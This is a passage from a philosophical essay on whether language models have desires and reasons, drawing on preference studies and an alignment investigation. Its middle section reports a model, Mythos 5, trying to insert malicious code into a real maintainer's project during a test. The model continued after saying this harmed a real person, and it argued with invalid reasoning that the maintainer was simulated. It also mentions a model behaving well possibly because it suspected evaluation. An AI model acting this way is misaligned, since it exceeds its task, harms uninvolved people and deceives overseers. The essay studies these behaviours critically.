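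Street's notion of valuing is the most demanding, because it involves experiencing one thing as counting in favour of another. Suppose an AI agent writes that it has conclusive reason to meet a deadline, and updating a piece of software is the only way to meet it. We could check whether the agent also judges that it has a reason to update the software. Some agents may value things if valuing is just a pattern of such judgements, but making these judgements is not enough if valuing requires conscious experience.

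Under Smith's condition for normative reasons, an agent must also be able to believe that it is open to criticism for failing to act on a reason. He suspects that the same capacity underlies the M'Naghten rule, a legal test of insanity based, roughly, on whether a defendant knew what he was doing and that it was wrong.

Unlike a shark, which plausibly has desires but no idea of criticism, a language model can explain why an agent would deserve criticism for deleting the failing tests instead of repairing the program, but it may not want anything. Smith requires the agent to believe such judgments, not just state them, so we would also check whether it applies this standard to its own work. Schroeder's theory doesn't require this belief.

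### Whether models have coherent preferences

The best-known evidence that language models have values comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They used a set of 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked 23 models to choose between pairs of them. They varied the order of the options and recorded how often each model chose each one. They then looked for numbers, called utilities, that would predict these choices. Each outcome *x* has an average utility μ(*x*) and a variance σ²(*x*), and the probability that the model prefers *x* to *y* is

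P(*x* preferred to *y*) = Φ( (μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)) )

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For example, if *x* has an average utility of 2, *y* has an average of 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose *x* about 84 per cent of the time.

Utilities predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. Larger models also had fewer cycles, in which a model prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*. Random choices would produce a cycle in a quarter of triples, but the largest models produced one in less than 1 per cent. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

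Mazeika and colleagues conclude that these models have value systems in a meaningful sense. But a coherent ranking isn't enough to show that a model has desires. A restaurant guide can rank thousands of restaurants without any cycles, and it has no desires about where people eat. Even the question about the fire only required the model to name a painting.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, question this coherence by examining whether a model's response to one set of reasons helps predict its response to others. Even the most capable models were significantly incoherent. Greater capability alone did not make models more coherent, though they were more coherent when they had time to reason. These results and the earlier evidence of coherence could both be right, since someone might rank holidays consistently but respond erratically to changes in price.

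A model with incoherent preferences may still have desires, because people's desires conflict too. A preference that changes with the wording of a question is a weaker candidate for a desire, since it is hard to say what would satisfy it. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites work by Rozen and colleagues in which the apparent consistency of models' values depended strongly on how the researchers elicited them.

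These preferences may not motivate anything. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) offered models outcomes they had ranked highly in return for better work. They conclude that coherent choices between outcomes are not evidence that the outcomes work as incentives or affect what a model does elsewhere. This undermines the inference from rankings to desires, although a person who wanted a reward might also fail to work harder for it if she didn't expect to receive it or was already doing her best.

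*AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) gives better evidence of dispositions, because its 20 models had to carry out the tasks they chose. The models chose the short version more often when a task was tedious than when it was creative. On a dispositional account, this is some evidence that they want to avoid tedious work. On Street's account, we would also need to know whether they see the tedium as counting against the work or only reproduce a pattern of human choices.

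A gap between the values models endorse and the choices they make would not by itself show that they lack values. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) compared ten models with 47 people, using a values questionnaire and decisions in particular situations. In both groups, endorsed values matched decisions only weakly, and nobody concludes from this that people have no values.

### A model that attacked what it said was a real person

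In a July 2026 security test by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research organisation, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that the attempt caused no real-world harm.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) simulated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They took a summary of the model's progress from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. They then either let the model continue for up to 50 turns or asked it about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

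After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. But even with all 16 additions, it continued the attack in every sample. When the researchers also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Six of the seven models they tested often attacked in conditions where, if asked, they said this would harm real people. When the question was only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

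Mythos 5's answers were about harm and the limits of the task, not about what it wanted, so they could be sincere even if the attack shows what it really wants. A burglar can sincerely agree that burglary harms people and still commit it. The answers are evidence that Mythos 5 wants to avoid harm only if judging something harmful normally involves wanting to avoid it.

On a dispositional account, the attack is better evidence of the model's desires than the answers are. The model persisted despite so much contrary information, which suggests a strong disposition to complete the task. But it did not attack in 22 of the 25 samples with an explicit instruction, so it also seems disposed to obey clear limits. Neither result suggests that it wanted to harm the maintainer, because the attack was a means of completing the task.

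On Schroeder's account, we should ask which considerations stood out to the models while they were working. Depending on the model, between 11 and 57 per cent of the attacks included explicit reasoning about harm to real people. When asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often gave bad arguments that he was simulated. For example, it cited a file in the project containing instructions for an AI coding assistant, but a human programmer who used such an assistant might have the same file. Every clearly invalid argument that Järviniemi and colleagues found was for the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. We would expect this if a desire to finish the task affected which considerations the model noticed. It could also be a sign of some concern about harm, since someone who did not care about a victim would not need an excuse.

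Street would give more weight to the answers if the model judges that harm counts against an attack, rather than just predicting harm. Its judgement in favour of attacking might then fail by its own standards, in which case it had a reason to stop even though it carried on. This depends on which judgement the model holds more deeply, which the experiment cannot show. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the model's training may carry over differently to long tasks and to direct questions. If so, the model may not have a single set of values from which to judge both.

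Good behaviour can be just as hard to interpret. The seventh model, Opus 5.5, did not attack, perhaps partly because it more often reasoned that it might be in a test of its alignment (roughly, whether it acts as its developers intend). If it refrained for that reason, its restraint does not show that it cared about the maintainer.

### Aims learned from people

Unlike the single-goal agent, a language model may acquire many aims that resemble human ones. It learns from text by people who want friendship, money, justice and much else, and representing what a writer wants helps it predict what she will write next. Developers then train it to behave as an assistant, sometimes using a written statement of values. In January 2026, for example, Anthropic published a new constitution that it uses to train its Claude models and that explains why they should act in certain ways.

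Mazeika and colleagues found that the preferences of more capable models were more alike, and they suspect that overlapping training text is a major cause. *Knowing But Not Doing* also found that the models' answers to the values questionnaire were much more alike than people's. But a model can represent human aims without having them, just as a novelist can work out what a murderer would do next without wanting to kill anyone.

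If a model does acquire such aims, they matter most to theories on which reasons depend on the agent's own attitudes. Suppose a model wants people to be safe, enjoys their trust and wants to be honest, and can free the stranger in the factory:

- **Hypotheticalism.** Helping could promote several of its final desires, so its reason could survive the loss of one. The explosion objection remains, because a model with more desires may also have more reasons to do harm.
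- **Proportionalism.** A strong desire for people's safety gives it a strong reason to help.
- **Idealised desires.** Better information and greater coherence can extend its existing concern for people to this stranger, though they could also weaken it.
- **Street's constructivism.** It has a reason to help if its values support helping, as most people's do.
- **Finlay's semantics.** The stranger's need was already a reason relative to his safety, and it is now important for the model as well.

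For Parfit, whether the stranger's need is a reason does not depend on the model's aims, though those aims may make the model more likely to respond to it. Smith's argument from agency also does not base the reason to help on the aims a model happens to acquire, but the model must be able to understand that it is open to criticism.

On the Humean theories, developers could remove the model's reason to help people by training away its concern for them. So even if human-like aims give existing systems moral reasons, the too-few-reasons objection might remain, because it concerns every possible agent.

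Models can also pick up aims that nobody would endorse. Mazeika and colleagues calculated from GPT-4o's choices that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. If this preference were a desire, proportionalism would imply that GPT-4o had a stronger reason to save one person in Japan than five in the United States. A Humean could reply, using Zhou and Ackerman's conclusion, that such preferences may not be desires because they may not motivate the model outside the experiment. But a model's apparent concern for people might then fail to be a desire for the same reason.

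### Following reasons that someone else supplies

Some researchers build reasons into AI systems explicitly. *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system with three parts. A moral module works out which kinds of action are permissible, the AI agent chooses the most effective way to act within those limits, and a guard blocks any action outside them. A moral advisor, such as a user or a committee of experts, corrects the system by telling it what it should have done and why.

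Suppose the agent is a therapy assistant, and a patient says something that suggests she may hurt herself. The advisor has already told the system that a risk of self-harm is a reason to ask further questions, so the moral module requires the assistant to ask them. But suppose the agent inside the system wants only to end conversations quickly, and asks the questions because the guard permits nothing else. On a desire-based theory, none of this makes the patient's danger a reason for this agent, even though the moral module represents it as one.

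The complete system might still have a suitable desire. If it finds another way to assess the danger when the patient changes the subject, it may pass the dispositional test for wanting to protect her. It doesn't matter that people programmed this disposition, just as it doesn't matter to Ronnie's reason how he came to love dancing. Jahn and colleagues leave the question open by treating such systems as if they were moral agents without claiming that they are.

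Explicit reasons can still make an agent's conduct easier to assess. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (Knoks and Slavkovik, 2026) discusses agents trained by reinforcement learning, which learn to maximise a numerical reward. Such an agent can justify its choice only by saying that it maximised the reward. Someone who gives money to Doctors Without Borders because most doctors have brown eyes does the right thing but responds to the wrong feature of the situation. With a system like GRACE, it is at least possible to check which feature the system used.

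That check shows what the system treats as a reason, which may not actually be a reason. If the advisor mistakenly told the therapy assistant that a patient's accent was a reason to doubt her, the assistant could follow this instruction as reliably as the one about self-harm.
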